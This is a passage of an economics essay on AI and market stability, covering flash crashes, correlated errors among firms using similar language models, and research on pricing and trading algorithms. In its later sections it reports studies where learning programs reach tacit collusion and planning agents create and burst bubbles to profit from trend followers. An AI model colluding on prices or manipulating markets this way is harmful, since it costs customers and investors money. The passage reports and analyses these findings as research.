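Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, emphasize the links between markets. Suppose a share trades on ten exchanges, each with offers to buy 300 shares near the current price. Arbitrageurs buy where the price is low and sell where it is high, so someone selling 1,000 shares on one exchange can in effect reach buyers on all ten. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach buyers for only 300 shares, and the price on that exchange collapses even though the other nine still have plenty of buyers.

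The evidence for this is that prices for the same share stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article about the research. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Arbitrageurs may have stopped trading between exchanges because prices were already moving too fast for them to trust their data, in which case the mismatched prices were partly a result of those fast moves.

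The two accounts fit together fairly well. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so its order book cannot have been split, and limited capacity better explains why it emptied. Broken links between markets help explain why the price fell so far, since with arbitrage working, buyers of shares in New York would have supported the price in Chicago. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, likewise found no single culprit and described arbitrageurs carrying the shock from one market to others.

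In 2015 prosecutors proposed another cause when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. Researchers who examined the whole order book millisecond by millisecond think it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

### Do speed races cause crashes?

Speed shortened the time buyers had to react. A person can barely see a price change and press a button in half a second, so the last drop was over before anyone not already running a program could buy. Fast firms can also withdraw within milliseconds, and nothing in the E-mini market obliged them to stay.

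But these facts are about what happens once heavy selling has begun. The claim that firms cause crashes by spending money on speed is much stronger, and the evidence for it is weak.

The sniping model from the speed race in shares offers one possible link. With nine investors and one price jump per unit of time, the spread was 0.20. If jumps become nine times as frequent, the same condition gives a spread of 1.00. So market makers who fear sniping should pull back just when prices get wild, which is step 3 of the mechanism. However, the spread in that model does not depend on what firms pay for speed. The expensive race and the thin order book both come from the exchange's rule for processing orders, and neither causes the other. (The model leaves out limits on how much a firm will hold, which mattered so much in 2010.)

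Data from more than one day also count against the strong claim. In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied sudden extreme moves in large American shares and found little evidence that fast firms had caused them. On average the firms bought when others were selling, which dampened the move. When several shares moved sharply at the same time, though, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. Fast traders seem to help in small local disturbances but not in general ones, which are the ones that matter for the stability of the whole market.

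Markets also broke down before anyone competed over milliseconds. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 23%. Many funds followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, selling futures whenever prices dropped, and some dealers stopped answering their telephones. Prices took about two years to recover, so this was not a flash crash, but it too involved price-insensitive sellers and intermediaries who withdrew.

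A direct test would compare how often crashes happen on exchanges that slow all traders down and on exchanges that do not. This is hard because large crashes are rare and exchanges differ in other ways. The evidence so far suggests that trading speed makes a crash faster and deeper once it starts, and may make order books thinner under stress.

### Flash events in 2025 and 2026

Similar events followed the 2010 crash. US government bond prices suddenly rose and then fell back in October 2014, and the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading one day in October 2016 before recovering much of the loss.

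Cryptocurrency markets had a severe flash crash on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Crypto exchanges let customers borrow heavily to bet on prices. When a bet loses too much, the exchange's software closes it by selling at once, whatever the price. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of such bets closed within a day. Some smaller coins lost more than half their value in minutes and soon regained much of it. Larger coins stayed lower because the tariff threat was real news, so the day was part flash crash and part ordinary fall. Forced selling is step 6 of the mechanism, and a fixed rule can produce it without AI.

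The chief of India's National Stock Exchange blamed algorithms for turmoil in the closing auction, which sets the day's final prices (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). He said that traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. His exchange runs the auction, and his view does not settle whether the algorithms or the auction's design were at fault.

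Other recent warnings concern conditions that could contribute to a crash. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reported that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told banks to strengthen their controls on algorithmic trading after finding failures that had left them with unintended positions. Banks often want to sell such positions quickly. Dempster (2026), who runs AI automation at the broker TradeStation, argues in *AI's Next Flash Crash?* that brokers should improve their controls before a crash forces them to. Her article is a warning about the future, so it is not evidence that AI has caused a crash.

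Investigators would need detailed records to work out what part AI played in a crash. Regulators took nearly five months to explain 36 minutes of trading in 2010, and they later ordered the industry to build the consolidated audit trail, a database of orders in American shares and options. The SEC is now considering scrapping the database in its current form and overseeing trading directly, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*. Even complete order records show what a program did but not why, so investigators would also need the firm's own logs to tell whether the program was a learning system or followed a fixed rule.

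An information race is most likely to start a flash event directly through false news. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American shares fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. On 7 April 2025 a false headline about a 90-day pause in tariffs moved the S&P 500 from a loss to a gain of more than 3% within minutes. The index lost that gain when the White House denied the story.

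Firms racing to trade on news have a reason not to check it. Suppose 95 headlines in 100 are true, the first firm to act on a true one gains 1, and a firm acting on a false one loses 5. A firm that always acts at once makes 95 − 25 = 70 on 100 headlines. A firm that spends two seconds confirming each story avoids the losses but arrives too late for the gains, so it makes nothing. Better software could narrow this difference by checking faster, or widen it if more firms can act on a headline in the first second and the first to act still takes the whole gain.

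## Correlated failure among firms that use similar AI

A correlated failure happens when many firms go wrong at the same time because they share a model, data, a supplier or a way of reacting. On 6 May 2010, for example, firms' trading programs shut down together because each firm had taken the same precaution, without coordinating. Correlated failures can happen in any market, including slow ones.

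### Failing together and failing in turn

In the Bank of England's scenario, many banks build on the same flawed model component and lose money together. This is a correlated failure, and each bank would have lost as much if it had not known about the others.

In a cascade, one lender's loss or action forces the next to act. For example, a lender that is short of cash sells its restaurant loans at a low price, which lowers the market price of such loans, and a second lender has to sell because its own loans now look worth less. In herding, lenders copy each other, as when a lender has doubts about restaurants but lends to them because everyone else does. Lenders that collude profit by keeping their interest rates high together, whereas nobody profits from a correlated failure. All three can look much like correlated failure from outside, because the lenders' results move together in every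 case.

Correlation between firms' failures need not raise the average number of failures. Suppose each of 100 lenders has a 5% chance of a crippling loss in any year. If their mistakes are unrelated, about five fail each year, and the chance that twenty or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all rely on the same model for everything, in most years none fails, and about once in twenty years all 100 fail. The average is still five a year, but borrowers can usually find another lender when five fail and can't when all of them do.

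### Why more firms do not help

Most industries lie somewhere between these extremes. Let N firms each hold a position with variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if the positions are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average position is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rv, divided by N²:

[Nv + N(N − 1)rv] / N² = v × (r + (1 − r)/N)

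With 100 firms and a correlation of r = 0.3 between any two firms' positions, the variance of the average position is 0.307v, where v is the variance of a single firm's position. It would be 0.01v if the firms were independent. The standard deviation of the average is therefore about 55% of a single firm's, compared with 10% for independent firms.

Adding firms shrinks only the second term. With r = 0.3, the average across 100 firms has a variance of 0.307v, about the same as the average across three independent firms. Increasing the number to 1,000 lowers the variance only to 0.3007v, and adding more firms can't bring it below rv.

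The formula applies to good decisions as well as bad ones. If a hundred funds buy the same share because it is underpriced, their agreement corrects the price sooner, so the danger comes from correlated errors.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered the worst losses in their history, while the S&P 500 rose over the week. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tried to reconstruct the episode. They could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better.

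The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then made 5.92% on Friday. Those figures leave out borrowing. A fund with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of its own capital would have lost more than a quarter of that capital by Thursday night. Khandani and Lo thought that much borrowing plausible because the strategy had become crowded. Its average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so funds had to borrow more to earn the same returns as before.

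Their explanation is that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, probably to raise cash after losses in an unrelated market. The sales pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold too. On this account, August 2007 was a cascade among firms that were already correlated. The Friday rebound fits, since prices that had moved only because of forced sales should recover once the sales stop. The explanation is still an inference from a simulated strategy.

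The funds had hired people with similar training, who had read the same research and tested their ideas on the same price histories. As far as anyone knows, the funds had not bought the same software. A firm that builds its own AI model from the same public data as its rivals could also end up trading much as they do.

### Why firms choose the same model

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used the example of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) to show that a shared algorithm can leave firms worse off even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than what each firm used before.

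Two firms choose from a long list of applicants, one of whom is outstanding. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. Each firm's own recruiter ranks her top half of the time, and the two recruiters' mistakes are unrelated. Both firms can also rent an algorithm that ranks her top 60% of the time. When the algorithm misjudges her it usually misjudges her badly, so she comes second on its list only 12% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

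| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own recruiter** | 37.5% | 35% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 45% | 36% |

Each firm does better by renting the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both rent it. Each then has a 36% chance of hiring the applicant, compared with 37.5% if both used their own recruiters, and the chance that neither hires her rises from 25% to 28%. This happens because the second firm no longer evaluates her independently after the first has overlooked her, but takes the next name on the same list.

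The loss is small here, and both firms would gain from sharing a better algorithm that put her in the top two more than 75% of the time. The argument therefore shows only that firms may choose too much similarity.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Renting different models makes firms less likely to fail together only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have given 33%. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

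Models from the same company agreed more. Also, the more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining mistakes matched, even if different companies had built them on different designs. If firms all move to the best models available, r will probably go up.

The overlap can be larger in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the fifteen models tested was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

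Choosing a model from a different family, meaning a group that one developer built along similar lines, does less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often pairs of open models accepted the same false claim. If the two models accept false claims at rates p and q, and r is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

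pq + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

In one test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version of the test it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This may be because the share also depends on how many false claims each model accepts. Suppose each accepts 20% of them. Both then accept 9.8% if r is 0.36, and 8.2% if r is 0.26. If r stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15%, both accept 6.8%. A moderate gain in accuracy reduces shared errors more than a moderate gain in variety, and a firm that picks an unusual but weaker model may lose more than it gains.

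The same problem can arise inside one firm. In *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), 21 AI agents each build an investment portfolio by a different method, but all run on the same language model. The paper warns that shared errors could turn this apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". The agents construct the portfolios with ordinary mathematical programs, which limits the risk to the steps where a language model judges the results.

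Kim and colleagues also simulated a hiring market with real job descriptions and résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a list of twenty, about 20% got none. That comparison overstates the harm, since good recruiters would also agree that some people are unsuited to the job. Two of the researchers have argued that a shared ranking can help applicants on average, because those who get offers tend to get several and can choose among them.

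In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation directly in trading decisions, rather than on exam questions or résumés. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, which left the models' reactions to other information, such as recent trends and analysts' opinions. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below about 0.010, so r, the correlation between models, was close to 0.5.

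Ross and colleagues also found that pairs of more capable models had more closely correlated remainders, while sharing a developer made no detectable difference. These results are suggestive at best because they come from only 21 pairs. Kim and colleagues, with far more data, also found that more accurate models share more mistakes, but they found that models from the same company did agree more.

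None of this shows that people would be less correlated than AI models. People are also drawn to attractive wrong answers, and traders all read the same news. Kim and colleagues cite one comparison, by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, which found that language models' answers on creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. The same may not hold for investment decisions.

### Thirty AI investors and one fund

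Correlated answers do not always lead to correlated actions. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI agents play a game about an investment fund in which each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

Fifty investors each own one share. Thirty of them decide, without talking to each other, whether to take 1 in cash today or stay invested, and the other twenty always stay. The fund has to sell assets in a hurry to pay those who leave, and gives up assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out. If W investors leave, each one who stays gets

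2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1.00 if twenty leave and 0.79 if all 29 of the others leave. An investor who expects a rush for the exit should therefore join it, and the fear of a run can cause one. Below θ = 0.5 everyone should leave regardless. Above 0.77 everyone should stay, because staying pays more than 1 even if the other 29 leave.

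The first group of agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it after every round. After 500,000 rounds of training, all thirty agents left when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. An investor who assumed that each of the others decided by tossing a coin would choose the same cut-off.

Anand and colleagues then made the fund risky, so that θ was the chance that it would pay out at all and investors who stayed got nothing if it failed. The average payoff was unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should have behaved as before. But the Q-learning agents now ran from sound funds, leaving even when θ was well above 0.77, up to about 0.85, where staying was better on average whatever the others did.

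The cause is the way the agents update their scores:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff

If θ = 0.8 and everyone stays, the fund pays 2 four times out of five, so the score for staying settles around 1.6, well above the certain 1 for leaving. Five failures in a row would cut it to 0.94. The chance of that is only 1 in 3,125, but thirty agents practising for so many rounds will meet such runs. An agent whose score for staying drops below 1 starts to leave, and then learns how often staying pays only from random experiments, which become rarer as practice goes on. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Each departure also lowers the payoff for those who remain.

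The result depends heavily on how the agents are trained. Agents that gave less weight to the latest payoff ran later, or not at all within the simulation. When a failed fund still paid back 0.75, the agents no longer ran from funds above the 0.77 line. A bank that tested such an agent on obviously sound funds would notice the fault before using it. But if thirty firms trained their agents the same way and skipped that test, all the agents would have the same fault, and nobody would notice until markets were under stress. Pricing algorithms that learn to act together can raise their own profits, but Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that these agents end up in a "lose-lose" outcome.

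The second group consisted of thirty copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. All thirty received identical instructions, with random variation set to its lowest. They left when θ was below 0.5 and stayed when it was above 0.77, and the risk of failure made almost no difference because they worked out the average payoff correctly. Between those values, where the right choice depends on what others do, some left and some stayed.

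Anand and colleagues analysed the written reasoning to find out why. At θ = 0.55, the copies calculated almost perfectly that leaving pays once about 13 others leave, but they disagreed about how many would. Some expected everyone to stay because that was best for all, some expected everyone to play safe, and others gave each investor even odds of leaving or planned for the worst. The instructions gave no reason to prefer any of these assumptions, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to determine which one a copy adopted.

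Firms that rent the same model may still act differently. These differences still do harm, because the fund sells assets at a loss to pay investors who withdraw, and its managers can't tell how many will.

The copies reasoned alike again when each received a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true value. All thirty expected the others to leave if their estimates fell below some cut-off, and each followed the same rule. In theory, the cut-off is about 0.57. At θ = 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed. Using inaccurate estimates makes the outcome more predictable but not always better. If θ is 0.52 and the estimates are off by at most 0.05, every copy leaves, although each would have received 1.04 if all had stayed.

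Anand and colleagues tested only one language model. When they described the same game without mentioning a fund or money, fewer copies of the model chose to leave. They suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious.

### Traders that do not copy

The fund game has no human players for comparison, but *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) does include a human comparison, because it repeats an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London.

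In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and may buy, sell or do nothing. Eight traders act in turn, and the price moves after each trade. In the first version of the game, the price reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so a trader should always follow her own signal. The professionals did so in 46% of decisions, and the four language models that Hansen and Lee tested did so in 61% on average. The professionals bought or sold regardless of their signal 19% of the time. The models did this 9% of the time, always against the crowd.

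In the second version, the price adjusts slowly because the market maker doubts that there is any news, so following the crowd can be profitable. The models still followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never followed the crowd, although doing so would have been profitable in more than a third of their decisions.

Some of this independence was a mistake. In one session, four of the last five traders had sold and the price had dropped to 15.52. A model with a bad signal bought anyway, because a bad signal still leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, for an expected value of 30. This calculation left out what all the earlier sales implied.

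In the second version, Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable. The models followed it in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A trading firm would presumably tune its agents for profit in a similar way. The reluctance to herd may therefore be a feature of untuned models that firms have good reason to remove.

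The most worrying result came when Hansen and Lee changed the signal colours from white for good news and blue for bad to red for good and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision backwards, buying on bad news and selling on good. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected, and all four are now old. A tired professional might make the same mistake, but 32 professionals would be very unlikely to all make it in every round. If every firm in a market used the model that failed, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

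### Less copying, more agreement

The finding that language models herd less than people is compatible with the finding that they synchronise the firms that use them, because a computer draws each trader's signal independently in the herding experiment. The traders' mistakes in that experiment are therefore unrelated unless they copy each other.

Firms that use the same model to read the same company filing get correlated signals, so they can be wrong together without herding. Suppose 100 traders each get a signal that is right 70% of the time, and none of them copies anyone. If the signals are independent, a majority of the traders are wrong at once in fewer than one in ten thousand cases. But if they all get the same signal from one model reading one document, all 100 are wrong in 30% of cases.

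Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models traded one asset alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. With ordinary news, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models' share of the market rose. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up only of these models, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market with only noise traders. Every order the models placed had moved the price in the right direction before the comments, but only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did so afterward.

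This test is rather harsh. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures obedience. The market also included no people, so we can't tell whether they would have believed the comments too. The useful finding is that adding more agents made the mispricing worse, because they all made the same error.

Experiments with classroom-style markets provide similar evidence. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models traded an asset whose true value anyone could calculate, a set-up in which people reliably produce bubbles. The models kept the price near the true value, and their strategies varied less than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that changes to the agents' instructions could make bubbles much larger or smaller. If that holds outside the laboratory, widely used instructions could contribute as much to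 correlated failure as a widely used model.

Most studies of shared mistakes have no human participants, and the herding experiment leaves out the shared documents. A more informative experiment would give professionals and language models the same public documents, let them trade, and compare how correlated the errors are within each group.

### AI advisers and forced selling

Even a high correlation between AI advisers' opinions may do little damage to a market as a whole. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which these advisers manage part of the money invested in shares on behalf of ordinary clients. Each adviser forms opinions about twenty large companies, trades on them, and checks the client's risk every day. Half of the clients have a rule to sell shares when prices become more volatile, and 30% have a rule to halve their holdings after a 15% loss.

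In September 2026 one company's chatbot accounted for about 80% of worldwide chatbot use. Assuming that concentration and the correlation that Ross and colleagues had measured, Kohli calculated that the advisers' opinions would vary as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients they served. If clients were spread thinly over a great many providers, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5.

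For any given share of the market that the advisers handled, selling across the whole market was about the same with one provider as with many. Kohli measured how far the advisers pushed down the index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The figure was 0.62% when they handled 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%. Opinions mostly move money between companies, since a client who dislikes one stock sells it and buys another. But the risk rules all respond to the same jump in volatility and make clients sell everything at once.

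Under these rules, advisers who reviewed every client daily caused about one and a half to two times as much forced selling as advisers with the same opinions who reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with AI advisers holding 10% of the market, a fall of 40% became about 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of the much slower 2008 decline, the low point was slightly higher than without the AI advisers, because they sold early and had started buying again.

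Kohli argues that shared opinions matter in a different way, by crowding clients into the same individual shares. The evidence is mixed. Stronger opinions did make the extreme moves in single shares larger, but dividing clients equally among ten providers reduced those moves by at most a few per cent, which is within the margin of error. The reduction was probably small because the providers' models give such similar opinions anyway.

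False bad news that reached only one provider lowered the index by 1.05% when that provider had 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% in both markets.

Kohli found that changing the rules reduced extreme falls more than changing the models did. Together, giving clients different thresholds, spreading large sales over five days and capping the advisers' daily trading cut these falls by 63%. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones had almost no effect.

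These advisers are formulas that Kohli set to match measured correlations, and the simulation used no language model. The central result also depends partly on the assumption that each client's normal division between shares and cash is fixed in advance, so the advisers' opinions are largely about which shares to hold. A real chatbot might tell millions of people to sell all their shares, and similar advice would then cause the kind of selling that only the risk rules cause in the simulation. In a March 2026 survey that Kohli cites, 62% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but nobody has yet measured how much money people move because of that advice.

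## Tacit collusion and manipulation by algorithms

Firms with good AI might also compete too little. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Competition law mostly targets agreements, such as a phone call in which rivals fix a price, so it may not cover programs that arrive at high prices by themselves.

### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose two sellers each earn 15 a day if both charge a high price and 10 a day if they compete. If only one cuts its price, it takes many of the other's customers and earns 25 a day until the other responds. After that they compete, and each earns 10.

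Write D for the profit from undercutting, C for the profit from colluding and N for the profit from competing. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a pound of profit is worth if it comes one period later, where a period is the time the rival takes to respond. Keeping the price high for ever is worth C/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

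δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N) = (25 − 15)/(25 − 10) = 0.67

A faster response shortens the period, which raises δ. The threshold stays at 0.67 because all three profits shrink in proportion. Suppose the only reason to discount the future is a 2% chance each day that the product goes out of date and sales end. A seller who undercuts can then expect the following:

| Rival responds after | δ | Extra profit before the response | Lost profit afterwards |
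|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.98 | 10 | 245 |
| 7 days | 0.87 | 66 | 217 |
| 20 days | 0.67 | 166 | 167 |
| 30 days | 0.55 | 227 | 136 |

Undercutting a rival is profitable if the rival takes 30 days to notice, but not if it takes 20 or fewer. If the rival's software matches the cut within a minute, the extra profit is less than a penny. Fast price matching therefore costs customers money because no firm has a reason to offer them a lower price. Speed also cost investors money in the race to snipe outdated share prices, but there the fastest firms took it from whoever had posted an offer.

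This kind of collusion works only if sellers can see each other's prices. Fast software doesn't stop a supplier from giving one customer a private discount. Collusion is also harder with more sellers. If five sellers share the same totals, each earns 6 from colluding and 4 from competing, while undercutting still brings 25. The threshold rises to 0.90, and rivals have to respond within four days instead of 20.

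### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The condition shows when collusion could last, but not whether anyone would reach it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, 2020) tested whether pricing programs would do so using Q-learning, the same simple method the simulated fund investors used, which keeps a score for each action. Two programs sold similar products, chose from 15 prices in each round, and remembered only the prices from the previous round. They could not communicate, and the economists told them nothing about collusion.

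In the main experiment, two programs settled into stable behaviour after about 850,000 rounds, on average. Their profits were then about 85% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn, which in the example above would be 14.25 a day instead of 10. The figure fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four. When the economists forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and over the following rounds both prices climbed back to where they had been. The price cut lost money overall for the program that made it, as the condition requires.

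Programs can also end up with high prices without punishing each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows this for Q-learners too simple to learn a strategy of reward and punishment. Each program updates its score only for the price it has just tried. When both charge a low price, both earn little, so both lower their score for it and tend to return to the high price at about the same time. They stop moving together if the designer gives each program enough feedback on what other prices would have earned. Some of the collusion in simulations therefore comes from a flaw in how the programs learn, which better design would remove.

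### Petrol stations and online shops

Germany is a good place to look for the same thing among real sellers, because its petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authorities since 2013. In the first version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster.

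Adoption raised profit margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both adopted, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn. Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, so the study based its estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it. Even so, the study infers both adoption and collusion from price patterns.

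Fast pricing can raise prices even if nobody colludes. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, 2023) tracked the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers in the United States. Compared with retailers that could change prices every hour, those that repriced daily charged about 10% more for the same products, and those that repriced weekly charged about 30% more.

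This pattern may reflect weaker competition. Suppose each of two shops sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units a day, and the goods cost nothing to supply. If both set prices simultaneously, each charges $4. Now suppose one shop sets its price once a week, while the other can respond at once. The slow shop knows that its rival will follow any price cut, so a cut wins fewer customers than it otherwise would, and its best price is $4.29. The fast shop's best response is $4.07. The fast shop is cheaper, as in the data, but both prices are higher than before and both shops earn more. Brown and MacKay estimated that such differences in pricing speed raised average prices by about 5%.

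Neither shop in this example punishes the other. Each does the best it can given the other's speed, so a regulator looking for collusion would find none.

### Speculators that hold back

In a financial market, people who know what an asset is worth can collude by trading less. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth 112, while others think it is worth 100. Each unit that anyone buys raises the price by 1.

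- If they compete, each buys 4 units. The price goes to 108 and each gains 16.
- If they act as a cartel, each buys 3. The price goes to 106 and each gains 18.
- If one sticks to 3 and the other buys 4.5, the price goes to 107.50 and the larger buyer gains 20.25.

By the condition above, collusion can last if δ is at least 2.25/4.25, or about 0.53. It leaves everyone else with a less accurate price, which moves half of the way to the true value instead of two thirds.

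Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, ran a richer version of this market with Q-learning speculators, usually two. The other participants were people who trade at random, a market maker that learns from past data, and long-term investors who buy when the price is low without trying to work out why. Without communicating, the speculators made more than competitive profits in two quite different ways.

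With little random trading and many long-term investors, the speculators learned a price-trigger strategy. A speculator can see the price but not the other's order. If random trades move the price by only 0.10, a speculator who sees a price of 107.50 instead of 106 can tell that somebody bought too much. The programs responded by trading aggressively, which cut everyone's profits, and the threat of this kept both restrained. If random trades move the price by 10, nobody can tell cheating from chance, and the threat fails. Dou and colleagues prove that perfectly rational speculators could not collude this way in a noisy market.

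The programs still earned extra profits in very noisy markets, because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose random trades push the price up or down by 5, with equal probability. A speculator who buys 3 units alongside a cautious rival gains either 3 or 33. One who buys 4.5 units either loses 2.25 or gains 42.75, which is better on average but worse when luck is bad. After some bad luck, a program gives buying 4.5 units a low score and stops doing it. This is the same hot stove effect that made simulated investors leave sound funds, but here the excess caution raises the programs' profits.

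In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Profits were above the competitive level when noise was low or high, but not in between. In both cases the market became less liquid and prices carried less information.

Dou and colleagues also found little sign of an arms race when they let each program choose how sophisticated its own learning would be. The programs often all settled on a fairly crude version, although any one of them could have gained by switching alone to a better one. In the model of financial expertise described earlier, firms instead buy too much expertise. I expect real firms to behave more like the firms in that model, because people choose the software and can see what a better program would earn.

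Market makers could also collude. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (2023), Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo used Q-learning programs as market makers, trading with customers who were sometimes better informed. The programs learned to protect themselves against adverse selection and to adjust their prices after each trade, much as in the Glosten-Milgrom example. But competition between them did not narrow the spread to the break-even level. The mark-up shrank as more programs joined, and tended to be smaller when customers were better informed.

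*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that human dealers in most of the 100 heavily traded shares it studied almost never quoted prices ending in an odd eighth of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. American prosecutors later found that dealers had telephoned colleagues who broke the custom. The calls gave prosecutors evidence they could act on, but there would be no such calls if trading programs learned the same custom from prices alone.

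### Creating a bubble on purpose

A Q-learner of this basic kind only reacts to what has worked before. A planning program also predicts how its trades today will change the prices it faces later. A follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026), gives speculators this ability and adds trend followers, who buy whatever has just risen and sell whatever has just fallen.

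Suppose good news raises a share's value from 100 to 110. Two speculators buy 200 shares between them while the price climbs from 100 to 116, paying 108 on average. Trend followers see the rise and buy those 200 shares at an average of 118. The price then falls back to 110. The speculators have made 2,000, of which 1,600 came from the trend followers and 400 from the people who sold them the shares.

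This is harder to sustain than simply trading less. Once the price is far above 110, each speculator wants to sell before the other does. If no large bubble forms, the speculators have little means of punishing one who deviates. In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating. They bought together, then sold together, and Goldstein (2026) describes the result in his slides as a "crash-like reversal".

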